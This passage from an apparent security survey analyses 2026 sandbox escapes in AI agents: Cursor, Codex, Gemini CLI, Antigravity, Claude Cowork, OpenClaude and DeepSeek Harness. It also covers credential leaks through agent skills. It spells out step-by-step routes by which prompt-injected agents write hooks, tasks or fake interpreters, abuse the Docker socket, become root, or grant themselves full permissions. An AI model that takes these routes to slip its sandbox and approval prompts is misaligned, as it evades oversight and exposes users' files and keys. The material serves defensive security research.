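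If developers forget an item, an allowlist rejects a legitimate filter, which users can notice and report, whereas a denylist lets an attack through. An allowlist works only if each permitted item is small enough to understand. A comparison does one thing, but allowing numpy brought in far more than Agenta's developers had meant to approve. Allowlists also suit search filters much better than an agent's general code, which needs loops, functions and libraries. For the hotel search, the framework could have avoided generated code by comparing each record's city with the value supplied by the model.

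### What to put underneath

A sandbox inside the language is still worth having. It can control which of the application's functions a program calls, which a container around the whole process can't do, and it can stop accidents, such as a generated script trying to delete the wrong file. vm2's documentation suggests using the library when the code comes from a relatively trusted source and needs to interact closely with the application, provided that other layers limit access to the network and files. An agent that reads strangers' web pages doesn't meet the first condition, because a stranger may decide what code it writes.

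For code from completely untrusted sources, the documentation recommends stronger isolation, such as a separate process, a container or a virtual machine. It lists the need to serialize data, or turn objects into plain text or bytes before they pass between processes, as a drawback of separate processes, but serialization also provides much of the protection. If enclave-vm had sent the failed tool's error as text, the program would have received a message with no link to the host's Function. The library isolated-vm, which Simek recommended in 2023, keeps sandboxed objects in separate memory within one process. It is now in maintenance mode, and its users have to update the JavaScript engine by hand.

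Stronger isolation layers can fail too. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the hosting company Vercel confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux on which Firecracker microVMs depend. This is a reason to keep a language-runtime sandbox inside the microVM, because an attacker then needs a flaw in both layers to reach the machine. Given vm2's record, though, the inner sandbox probably delays attackers more than it stops them.

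Two layers also do little to protect credentials that sit between them. If a Node.js process inside a container holds an API key, code that escapes the inner sandbox can take the key without touching the container. Kodem, which sells security monitoring, recommends keeping credentials out of such processes unless the work requires them. For an agent whose tools need powerful keys, this means running those tools in a separate process from the code the model writes.

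## Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity: files the agent writes and the host runs

Coding agents on a developer's computer run Git, Python, package managers and any other programs a project needs, so a sandbox inside one programming language can't contain them. Their makers rely on the operating system to let the agent's commands write in the project folder and to block writes almost everywhere else. In July 2026, the security company Pillar published seven ways around this boundary in four products. Cursor and Google's Antigravity are code editors with a built-in agent, while OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal. In most cases, the agent stayed within its sandbox and wrote a file in the project folder, and a program outside the sandbox later ran that file.

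### How the operating system confines an agent

On macOS, all four products can use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. The product writes a policy, called a profile, and starts each command under it. The kernel then checks requests from the command, and from any process it starts, against the profile. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why Cursor chose Seatbelt. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome still uses it.

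On Linux, Cursor combines Landlock, which limits the files a process can reach, with seccomp, which blocks unsafe system calls. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses seccomp with bubblewrap, which gives a process its own view of the file system.

By default, Codex's sandbox blocks network access and allows writes only in the project folder and temporary folders such as /tmp. Within the project folder, the agent still can't change .git, which holds the repository's history and settings, or .codex, which holds Codex's own settings. Cursor's documentation from August 2026 describes similar defaults. An unofficial copy of the Gemini CLI docs from December 2025 lists a looser default profile for macOS, which restricts writes but allows network access.

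These limits are meant to let the agent work without constant permission prompts. Betts and colleagues warn that people who approve every command stop reading the prompts carefully, and they report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also lists less approval fatigue as a benefit. Any fix that brings the prompts back therefore loses some of this benefit.

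### Pillar's seven findings

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, summarise the findings:

| Product | What the agent did | What acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Used macOS features that the policy had not blocked | The macOS service that opens applications | Google lowered the severity |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Sent requests to Docker Desktop | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI paid a bounty but called it informational; Google said its documentation covered the risk |
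| Cursor | Replaced the Python program in a project's environment | The editor's Python extension | Cursor fixed it |
| Cursor | Created a Git repository with its settings in an unusual folder | The editor's Git extension | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Ran a "safe" Git command that can write files | Git, when someone next used it | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
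| Cursor | Wrote a settings file for hooks | The part of Cursor that runs hooks | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Wrote a settings file for tasks | The editor's task runner | Google lowered the severity |

Each attack starts with a prompt injection, for example in a project's README. Most of Pillar's demonstrations instead gave the agent the instructions directly, because that is easier to reproduce. They show what happens when the model complies but don't measure how often it would.

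Pillar sells software that tracks which files an agent writes and which programs then run them, so it has a commercial interest in this problem. But the vendors confirmed most of the flaws, and other researchers have found many like them. In their talk *Bad Vibes*, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks counted at least 81 reports to makers of coding agents before they stopped. Those reports had led to 18 CVEs, some not yet public. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, but that would not easily explain why the same bugs appear in many products.

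### A policy that allows by default

Lisichkin (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* that Antigravity's Seatbelt profile was a denylist rather than an allowlist, so it allowed anything it did not list.

Antigravity's profile allowed the agent to contact Launch Services, which opens applications on macOS. These applications run outside the sandbox of the program that requested them. As a safeguard, macOS tags files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services refuses to run tagged files. However, some types of file system can't store the tag, and the profile did not stop the agent from mounting such a file system. The agent could assemble an application there and have Launch Services open it with the user's full permissions. Apple patched an earlier version of this trick in 2023, but according to Lisichkin the patch makes no difference under a profile that allows operations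 by default.

The attack required the terminal sandbox to be on, commands to run without approval, and Secure Mode to be off. Secure Mode is Antigravity's strictest setting and is on by default. Lisichkin replies that people choose automatic approval once they tire of clicking to approve commands, and that those who turned on the sandbox believe it protects them.

The other three products deny by default, which blocks this route. Most of the extra work falls to the vendor's engineers, who have to find every system service that ordinary developer tools need. If they miss one, a user's build may hang for no visible reason.

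### Project settings that act as code

Cursor can read settings written for Claude Code, including hooks, which run commands automatically. In another post in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen (2026) describes having the agent create a Claude settings file with a hook for the end of its turn. When the turn ended, Cursor ran the hook's command outside the sandbox without asking the user. The sandbox would have blocked the same command if the agent had run it directly.

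The vulnerability is CVE-2026-48124. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) gives GitHub's severity score of 8.5 and warns that the hook could persist across turns. CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in June 2026, according to GCVE (2026).

The mistake probably came from supporting another product's format. The write rules that Betts and colleagues published cover .vscode and most of Cursor's own settings folder, but not .claude. Cursor's list from August 2026 includes the JSON files in .claude.

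Antigravity had a similar gap. It is built on Microsoft's editor VS Code, which can run a saved command, called a task, whenever someone opens a project. Antigravity's file-writing tools already refused to change certain files in the .vscode settings folder, but Lisichkin (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* that they did not protect the tasks file. The agent could write a task there and change the setting that makes the editor ask before running it. In the demonstration, the planted instructions finally had the agent ask the user to restart Antigravity so that the task would run.

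### The Python environment, step by step

A Python virtual environment is a folder that gives a project its own Python interpreter and packages. Cursor comes with a Python extension that looks for these environments and starts each interpreter to find out its version. The extension runs outside the sandbox. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3*, used it as follows:

1. The agent reads planted instructions and looks for a virtual environment in the project. If there is none, it creates one. The sandbox allows this because the folder is inside the project.
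2. The agent replaces the environment's interpreter with a script. The script carries out the attacker's commands and then starts the real interpreter.
3. The extension searches for environments when the user opens or reloads the project, or when a new environment appears.
4. The extension finds the script and runs it to ask for the version. The attacker's commands run with the user's permissions, outside the sandbox.
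5. The real interpreter answers, so the extension gets the version number it expected and the user sees nothing unusual.

The extension recognises an environment by its contents, and an executable file in the right place with an empty marker file beside it is enough. Blocking writes to folders with the usual names, such as .venv, would therefore not have fixed the flaw. Lisichkin confirmed this in February 2026 with folders called data_cache and build_output. He recommends turning off the automatic search or stopping sandboxed commands from creating the executable and marker files anywhere in the project. Cursor has fixed the flaw.

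Cursor's sandbox also protected Git settings by name. It blocked writes to .git/config, where Git normally keeps them, because they can specify a helper program that reports which files have changed. But Git allows a repository to keep its settings in another folder. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4*, Cohen (2026) had the agent create such a repository and add a helper. Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository, checked its status and ran the helper outside the sandbox.

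Codex's documented rule is better. If .git is a file that points to another folder, Codex makes that folder read-only as well. But the documentation describes this only for the .git entry at the top of a writable folder, and Cohen's repository was in a subfolder.

### Commands trusted by name

In the Codex finding, the command ran outside the sandbox and without approval, because Codex exempted a list of commands that it treated as safe whatever their arguments. The list included "git show", which normally displays a saved change.

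*The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) points out that the command also has options that save its output to a file and control what the output contains. An agent following planted instructions could use them to overwrite the repository's settings and make Git use the attacker's program to compare files. The next time someone ran "git diff", which is how many developers review an agent's work, Git would run that program with the user's permissions.

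Pillar reported this on 7 January 2026. Bugcrowd, which screened the report for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel argues that refusal is probabilistic, and that nothing else in Codex would have stopped the command once a model complied. OpenAI accepted the report, scored the flaw 8.6 and released a fix on 4 February. According to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and any settings they override, and requires approval unless the command is read-only.

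### The Docker socket

Docker Desktop runs containers on a developer's computer. Its background service takes requests through a socket, a local connection point for programs, and has more access to the computer than the sandboxed agent does.

Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, used the same attack on Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. On a Mac, the agent uses Docker to start a container with full privileges. The agent then connects from inside the container to the channel Docker Desktop uses to share files with the Mac. This lets it read and change the user's home folder, including SSH keys. The agent's own process never writes outside the project, so the Seatbelt profile has nothing to block.

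The attack requires network access, partly because macOS treats connecting to the socket as a network operation. Cursor and Codex block network access by default, so the user must have enabled it.

Pillar's summary table lists the issue as fixed, but only Cursor, which rated it high severity, had fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but marked it informational and declined to issue a CVE. It reasoned that Codex denies access to sockets unless the user allows a particular one. OpenAI's documentation supports this only in part, because the socket rule belongs to an optional network proxy that is off by default. A user who turns on network access without the proxy gets unrestricted outbound connections. Pillar's test command turned on network access this way, so the rule may not have applied.

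The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explained the risk. That is a weak answer if the default profile still allows network access, because users would then be exposed without changing any settings.

### A search tool that ran before Secure Mode

Pillar had reported a more direct flaw in Antigravity in January 2026 and published it in April. The agent's built-in tool for finding files by name passes the model's search text to a command-line program. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* that the program treated text beginning with a hyphen as an option, and that one of its options runs another program on every file it finds. Planted instructions could make the agent save a script in the project and then run it through a file search.

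Secure Mode, which is meant to keep every command in the sandbox, did not stop the attack because Antigravity treated the search as a built-in tool call and ran it before applying the checks for shell commands. Pillar confirmed the attack with Secure Mode on and automatic command execution off, so even a cautious user was exposed. Google fixed the flaw by 28 February and later paid a bounty.

As in the Semantic Kernel case, the flaw is an unchecked parameter, and the fix is just as ordinary. The tool can reject text that isn't a plausible file name, or signal to the program that no more options follow.

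### Google's downgrade

Google accepted the two July findings as valid but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. It said an attacker exploiting the profile flaw would need social engineering, or a user who trusts a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing the site Neowin, reported that Google had not patched either flaw.

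Google's argument has some merit. The profile attack works only after a user has turned off Secure Mode and waived approvals. The task file does nothing until someone reopens the project. Both attacks also require the model to follow the planted instructions, which current models usually refuse to do on any single attempt.

People often use these agents to read unfamiliar repositories. When a developer asks for help with a new package, the agent reads its README, its code comments and perhaps its public issues, and the developer doesn't feel they have decided to trust a stranger. The attack doesn't depend on the request to restart the editor either, because the task would run the next time the user opened the project. GitHub gave Cursor's hook flaw a severity score of 8.5 and rated its attack complexity as low, although that attack also starts with a malicious project or planted instructions.

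A lower rating seems reasonable for the profile flaw but is harder to defend for the task file, which Pillar presents as a bypass of Secure Mode. Difficulty of exploitation is a better reason to pay a smaller bounty than to leave a known flaw unfixed, especially when blocking one more file would close that route.

### Remedies and interruptions

Protecting settings files causes few interruptions, since an agent seldom needs to change them. Operators can extend the protection to other files and folders. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes .devcontainer, a folder of instructions for building a development container, read-only inside a writable project.

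But the protection is often incomplete. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman filed more than 40 reports of file-system flaws across 15 products. Some products used case-sensitive checks for file names on computers that ignore capitalisation. On macOS, some protected a settings file but not its folder, so an agent could prepare the file in an unprotected folder and then rename the folder. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber found in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1* that Claude Code's Linux sandbox protected one settings file only if it already existed when the sandbox started, and in most projects it didn't. Anthropic fixed that flaw, CVE-2026-25725, within 16 days.

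Broader restrictions soon get in the way of ordinary work. A user on Google's developer forum complained in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* that Antigravity's sandbox blocked Python environments and JavaScript packages. One workaround was to disable the project's list of ignored files between commits. The blogger DeepakNess turned the same sandbox off because it kept asking to run one command. Two complaints are weak evidence about users in general, but they show why forbidding agents to create Python environments would be a disruptive way to prevent the Python attack. Turning off the extension's automatic search would disrupt much less.

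Cohen recommends asking the user before a hook from the project runs on the host, with a prompt that names the command and the file it came from. New hooks and startup tasks are rare, so these prompts would add few interruptions.

*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) that let planted instructions change environment variables without the user's approval. Even a careful user could then approve a command that looked harmless but did something quite different.

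Some products reduce the burden of approvals by giving them to another model. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, according to a copy of its documentation from Tech Dev Notes (2026), a classifier judges calls that are neither on the allowlist nor able to run in the sandbox. Codex has a similar reviewer, but it reviews only actions that already need approval. An agent that writes a dangerous settings file in a location the sandbox permits would therefore never trigger a review. Cohen's stronger remedy is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's commands, which avoids both the prompt and the reviewer. A hook that needs to run on the host would then require approval.

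Checking the full invocation, with all its arguments and settings, is clearly better than trusting a command's name, but the checker has to read the command exactly as the shell will. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), published in September, describes a case where Codex's checker and Microsoft's PowerShell interpreted one marker differently, so a Git command that writes files could again run without approval. Gemini CLI had a related problem. Google's first fix for another flaw picked out the commands in a line of PowerShell, but Ashkenazi and Tsukerman got past it with a kind of function call that PowerShell doesn't count as a command.

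Removing Git from the safe list would avoid this guesswork, but the user would get a prompt every time the agent looks at a change. Skipping the prompt but keeping the sandbox would interrupt the user less. Codex's sandbox now makes .git read-only, so the "git show" attack would fail inside it even if the checker missed the dangerous option. When Cursor introduced its sandbox, it said in *Agent Sandboxing* that it had chosen this approach over a very detailed allowlist, but as of May 2026, commands that a Cursor user adds to the allowlist still skip the sandbox.

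Ashkenazi and Tsukerman advise running the coding agent in a container or virtual machine. If the editor's extensions run there too, the same restrictions apply to them, and the user gets no extra prompts. Virtual machines have also had escapes, which the next section covers. The project folder usually has to remain shared with the host, so a developer who later opens it in an ordinary editor could still run whatever the agent left there.

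## Claude Cowork, OpenClaude and DeepSeek Harness: reaching what governs the sandbox

How strict a sandbox is has to depend on something outside the agent's code, such as a list of shared folders, a setting, or a service that starts the agent's commands. Claude Code's Linux sandbox, which left one of its own settings files unprotected, was a small example of what can happen when the agent can reach these controls. Several larger examples followed in 2026, including one in which the agent's code ran in a full virtual machine.

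### SharedRoot: the whole Mac behind one account

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic gave it a stronger boundary than Claude Code's because its users are less likely than programmers to judge a shell command correctly (InfoQ, 2026). On a Mac, code that Claude writes can run in a Linux virtual machine. The user connects a folder to the session, and the agent is supposed to see only that folder.

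On 23 July 2026, Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw called SharedRoot that gave the agent access to the rest of the user's files. According to Antipov (2026), in *Дайте ИИ одну папку, и он заберёт весь ваш компьютер*, a Russian-language account of the research, Cowork shared the Mac's entire file system with the virtual machine, with permission to read and write. Only processes running as root in the virtual machine could open it.

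The attack therefore needed only a way to become root:

1. The researchers connected a folder to a new session and sent the agent one short message.
2. The agent exploited CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the networking part of the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary process become root. At this point it was root only inside the virtual machine.
3. As root, it opened the shared file system. It could then read and change whatever the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, and Cowork did not ask for permission again.

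The researchers sent the message themselves. An outside attacker would have had to plant instructions in something the agent read, and Claude might have refused to follow them.

Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, although TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls it a zero-day, which usually means that no fix exists yet. Updating the Mac would not have helped, because the Linux kernel came with Cowork and users depended on Anthropic for a newer one.

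### What sharing a folder changes

A virtual machine can see only the parts of the host's disk that the host shares with it. Cowork shared files through VirtioFS, a file-sharing system for virtual machines, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. When code in the virtual machine opens a shared file, software on the host does the reading or writing. The attack didn't have to break Apple's virtualization software, just as the Semantic Kernel attack didn't have to break Hyper-V.

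A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who defeats that kernel should gain only the virtual machine. If the host shares a single folder with it, the attacker can also reach that folder, but nothing else on the host. Cowork shared all of the host's files and relied on the virtual machine's Linux kernel to keep ordinary processes away from them, so a single kernel flaw was enough to expose them, as it can be with a container.

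Some of Accomplish AI's recommendations, such as restricting automatic loading of kernel modules and tightening the system call filter, would make it harder to become root. These are worth doing, but the next kernel flaw may not depend on the features they restrict.

Accomplish AI also recommends that Cowork share only the selected folders or make the Mac's file system read-only. A read-only share would stop the agent from planting a startup script on the Mac, but the agent could still read an SSH key and send it out by any route the network rules allow. Sharing only the selected folders is the better fix, although it still exposes any .env file inside them.

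Anthropic had described Cowork in roughly those terms. In InfoQ's summary of the original design, the virtual machine received only a selected workspace, and credentials stayed in the Mac's keychain, its encrypted password store. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine to make Cowork more reliable. The wider share may date from that change, or the description may have covered only what an ordinary process could open. Either way, the keychain wouldn't have protected SSH keys, which are usually stored as ordinary files.

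The gap between description and behaviour matters because outsiders rely mostly on the description. Willison (2026) complained that sandboxes rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, and called Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own sandboxes "fantastic". Two months later, Accomplish AI found the wider share by testing the product.

In one version of Claude Desktop, administrators can limit which folders users attach, according to Anthropic's documentation. This would help if an employee tried to attach an entire home folder, but it probably wouldn't have stopped SharedRoot, which didn't depend on which folder the user attached.

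### The move to the cloud

Anthropic closed the SharedRoot report as informational and, according to Antipov, released no separate fix. Cowork now runs tasks in the cloud by default, where this attack doesn't work.

Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw had exposed about 500,000 Mac users with local sessions before the change, and said that anyone who still chose local execution remained at risk. The new default greatly reduces the number of people exposed, but it doesn't fix the flaw in local sessions.

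The virtual machine also covers only part of a local session. According to Anthropic's support page, the agent loop, Claude's file tools, web fetching and local plugins run directly on the user's computer. The application's permission system is responsible for restricting them to the connected folders.

### The Windows report

Three weeks before SharedRoot, the security company Armadin published a different attack on Cowork, this one on Windows. On Windows, a system service passes commands to Cowork's Linux virtual machine, which runs under Hyper-V. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how Armadin took control of that service.

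The service accepted commands only from programs with Anthropic's digital signature. Armadin got around this by making Anthropic's own signed program load a malicious library, whose commands the service then accepted. The service also passed on two options without checking them. One let a command run as any existing user in the virtual machine, including root. The other replaced the list of web domains that the command could contact. Using both, Armadin escaped the inner sandbox around each command, gained control of the virtual machine and sent the machine's password file to an outside server.

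Armadin reported this on 20 March 2026. Four days later, Anthropic replied that it did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

Anthropic has a good argument when it comes to this attack. Armadin started on the Windows host and got into the virtual machine, whereas an agent escaping its sandbox would go the other way. Someone who can run code as the user can generally read that user's documents and keys without involving Cowork. The attack mainly gives an intruder a place to hide, since security software on the computer has trouble monitoring activity inside a virtual machine. The service could remove much of that benefit by refusing both options. Armadin's advice to uninstall Claude Desktop wherever an organisation doesn't need Cowork would also work, but it seems drastic for this flaw alone.

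Other security bodies do assign CVEs to flaws with the same precondition. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) covers the disk image that Cowork uses to start its virtual machine on a Mac. Cowork did not verify the image's contents, so someone who could already run code as the Mac user could alter it, as Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) explains. Cowork would then run the attacker's code each time the virtual machine started, with access to the shared folders. AHA! reported the flaw to Anthropic on 3 May and recorded no response. The case for a CVE is stronger here than for Armadin's attack because a single intrusion could give the attacker lasting access.

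### Whose code counts as an attacker's

The "prior local code execution" reason Anthropic gave for Armadin's report doesn't fit SharedRoot, which doesn't require anyone to run anything on the Mac beforehand. The hostile code runs inside the virtual machine, where Cowork normally runs code, and the virtual machine exists to contain that code if something goes wrong.

In a May post quoted by Willison, Anthropic set the goal of "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach", and gave the example that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter. The sandbox in SharedRoot did not meet that goal, because root in the virtual machine could read the user's SSH keys.

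The kernel flaw was in Linux, a fix existed, and new sessions run in the cloud, so Anthropic could fairly give SharedRoot a lower priority. These facts are weaker grounds for calling it informational, because Anthropic chose to share the whole disk, and another kernel flaw could expose local users in the same way.

### OpenClaude: a switch among the tool's arguments

In SharedRoot, the agent had to exploit a kernel flaw. OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent that works with models from several providers, let the model turn the sandbox off with a shell tool parameter called dangerouslyDisableSandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) explains that OpenClaude included this parameter in the tool description it sent to the model, so the model could set it in any tool call. Another setting, on by default, allowed commands to run outside the sandbox. If planted instructions persuaded the model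 to set the parameter, the model could run any command on the host.

OpenClaude made the same mistake as Semantic Kernel, but with a more powerful parameter that let the model choose whether the sandbox applied at all, rather than where a file went. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), OpenClaude's own threat model calls the model an "untrusted principal", a party whose requests the program shouldn't simply trust. The developers hadn't applied that principle to the argument that controlled the sandbox.

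The parameter was probably added because some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox. The model receives the error first, so it makes sense to let the model request an exception, but someone else has to grant it. The flaw scored 9.3 on the newest version of the CVSS scale and 9.8 on an older one, and OpenClaude fixed it in version 0.5.1.

### DeepSeek Harness: permission from its own web server

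DeepSeek Harness did require approval when an agent asked to leave the sandbox. The agent could avoid asking by changing the session's permissions itself.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the program in August 2026. It runs coding agents on a developer's computer, and the developer controls them through a page in the browser. The page sends requests to a small web server on the same computer, and one of those requests changes how much freedom the agent has. OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* describes how a sandboxed agent could send that request too:

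1. The agent reads planted text and runs a shell command. Ordinary shell commands need no approval.
2. The command contacts the harness's web server over loopback, the network connection a computer uses to reach itself. The sandbox limits where the agent can write files but leaves loopback open.
3. The server checks whether the request names a trusted address in its Host header, a line that states which site the sender wants. The command fills in the expected address.
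4. The server gives the session full access and turns off approval prompts.
5. Later commands run outside the sandbox, and the user sees no prompt.

The session log recorded the user as the source of the change because the harness couldn't distinguish the agent's command from a click in the browser.

OX Security also checked that the sandbox had been working. It created two sessions with the same default settings and sent the request from only one. Both then tried to write to a folder outside the project. The write succeeded in the session that had changed its permissions, and the sandbox blocked it in the other. OX Security sells software for monitoring agents, but its test is more careful than those in many such reports. OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) describes the same faulty check and lists a severity score of 9.4.

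The Host header check was meant to stop DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious website makes its own domain name point to the visitor's computer so that the site's scripts can talk to programs there. The browser still puts the website's name in the header, and the scripts can't change it, so the server rejects the request. A shell command can set the header to any value, including one the server accepts.

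Both reports fault the server for trusting the header without checking the address the connection came from. Checking that address would stop an outsider who reaches the server directly over a network, but not the sandboxed agent, whose request comes from the same computer as the server. To stop the agent, the harness has to block loopback inside the sandbox or require proof that the request comes from the user, such as a secret token the agent cannot read. On macOS, the vulnerable version's sandbox blocked file writes but allowed almost everything else, so a token in an ordinary file would have offered little protection.

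The same flaw could leak credentials without any sandbox escape. If a developer had made the server reachable from other machines, for example through a tunnel, anyone able to connect could download every stored conversation without a key. Those conversations may include tool responses, which would contain any password or token that a command had printed.

OX Security reported the flaw on 24 August, and version 0.1.2-alpha.1 fixed it three days later. The company tested that version on 30 August and confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

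### AutoJack and the trust in localhost

Many developer tools treat a request over loopback as coming from the developer, and Docker's socket treats local programs in much the same way. This was fairly safe while developers chose most of the programs on their computers, but an agent may run code or load pages that a stranger wrote.

In June, Microsoft (2026) demonstrated the problem with AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, a tool from Microsoft's researchers for prototyping agents. The tool's development version had a local service for starting MCP servers. The service ran whatever command the request contained, without checking that it would start an MCP server.

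In the demonstration, a developer asked an agent on the same computer to summarise a web page. The agent opened the page in its browser, and a script on the page connected to the local service and made it start a program under the developer's account. The attack didn't require the model to follow any instructions on the page. Microsoft notes that its filter for planted instructions might catch text that steers an agent to such a page, but can't stop the script once the page has loaded.

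Two protections failed. AutoGen Studio's login check skipped the service's address because its developers expected the service to do its own check, but it never did, so even a developer who had turned on logins was exposed. The second protection was that the service accepted only connections that gave localhost, the computer's name for itself, as their origin. A browser normally reports the address of the page as the origin, wherever the browser runs, so Microsoft's explanation that pages in the agent's browser pass this test because the browser runs on the same computer is incomplete. The test is weak against agents in any case, because a code-running tool can connect without a browser and send any origin.

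The repaired service stores the command in advance, accepts only a one-time identifier for it, and goes through the normal login check. But AutoGen Studio can still run with logins turned off, and in that mode a program on the same computer could presumably store a command and submit its identifier itself.

The stable version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, did not contain the flaw. Microsoft stated that no PyPI release did, but The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable service in both. Few people were exposed, because Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for them. At the time of the article, no repaired package was available, so anyone who had installed a pre-release had to get the code from GitHub.

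Microsoft's general rule is that a service with this much power needs authentication even if only the local computer can reach it. Authentication doesn't protect the service if it relies on something the caller controls. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes a connector for the coding agent OpenCode that accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved script. Code in the sandbox could put that path in its own command line and then call tools on the host, including ones that look up secrets, without the model requesting them. Version 1.0.28 fixed the flaw.

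Microsoft also advises running a browsing agent under a different user account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine. A separate account can keep the agent away from the developer's files and tokens, but it normally uses the same loopback interface, so the agent can still reach an unauthenticated service there. A container usually has its own loopback interface, unless the operator has connected it to the host's network.

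## Agent skills: secrets printed to output and read by the model

Passwords can end up in an agent's stored conversations, like those in DeepSeek Harness, without an attacker or a flaw in the sandbox. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that 520 of the 17,022 agent skills examined leaked credentials. In about two thirds of those 520, the developer had carelessly left in code that printed or logged a key or token, usually for debugging.

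### How a log line reaches the model

A skill keeps its plain-language instructions in a SKILL.md file, often alongside scripts that do part of the work. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, Claude always has the skill's name and description in its context. When a request matches the description, it reads the rest of SKILL.md and runs the scripts through the shell. The scripts' output, including error messages, enters the context, but their code does not. Leaving the code out saves space, but it also means the model usually won't know that a script prints a key until the key is in its context.

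One of the skills in the study connects an agent to Google Workspace, Google's office software. Its script printed two tokens, an access token that opens the user's account and a refresh token that obtains new access tokens. The leak works like this:

1. The agent runs the script to log in to the user's account.
2. Google returns the tokens and the script prints them. For a developer testing the script alone in a terminal, this is a handy check.
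3. The harness captures the output and adds it to the context as a tool response.
4. Later, the agent reads a web page with planted instructions that ask for the tokens. If the model complies, it can copy them from its context into a message or a web request.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this leak in a sandbox with planted instructions. They add that someone could also ask the agent to show the tokens. This matters if a team shares the agent, but hardly at all if only the account's owner talks to it.

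Error messages can leak secrets in the same way. PolicyLayer's *Credential leak via error messages* lists failed database connections and services that repeat the authorization header of a rejected request. PolicyLayer, which sells a filter for tool traffic, concedes that as of April 2026 it had found no named, reproduced case of a live key passing from an error through an agent into a public transcript.

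An agent with a shell can often read the user's keys, so planted instructions could make it print them even if no skill exposes them. Careless printing by a skill matters most when the agent had no other way to get the secret, as with a token that a script has just received. It may also matter when a model would refuse to open a credentials file but would repeat a line already in its context.

### From 170,226 skills to 520

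Chen and colleagues took their sample from SkillsMP, a marketplace for open-source skills that listed 170,226 on 12 February 2026. They chose a tenth of these at random and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They searched descriptions and code for words such as "token" and for the prefixes of common API keys. This matched 8,679 skills, and they set the other 8,343 aside.
2. In the descriptions, they looked for credential words close to verbs such as "send" or "log", and for phrases typical of prompt injection or of tricks to make people reveal keys. In the code, they looked for credentials passed to functions that print, write files or use the network. This left 3,156 candidates.
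3. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in a Docker container, with mock credentials in environment variables, settings files and, where the skill asked for them, arguments. Each mock credential carried a marker that identified the skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with planted instructions in the material it read. They kept any skill that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run, which left 1,427.
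4. Three of the authors reviewed all 1,427 by hand. They judged 907 benign, 437 vulnerable through carelessness and 83 malicious.

Each of the 907 benign skills sent a credential somewhere, but its documentation declared the transfer and its task required it. A weather skill, for example, has to send its key to the weather service. A sandbox can record a transfer but can't determine whether it is legitimate, so the total of 520 depends on the reviewers' judgement. They agreed well, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Most of the disputes concerned skills that sent credentials in ordinary runs but resisted the planted instructions.

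The first two steps probably missed some leaks. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it stopped tracking a key once a program copied it into another variable.

The 520 skills are 3.1% of the sample. If that rate holds for the whole marketplace, about 5,200 skills leaked credentials, about 4,400 through carelessness and 800 through malice. Sampling error alone would put the total between roughly 4,800 and 5,600. These figures describe one marketplace on one day, and they count skills rather than users. They may also count the same mistake many times, because people copy skills. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills on ClawHub, another marketplace.

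### The ten patterns

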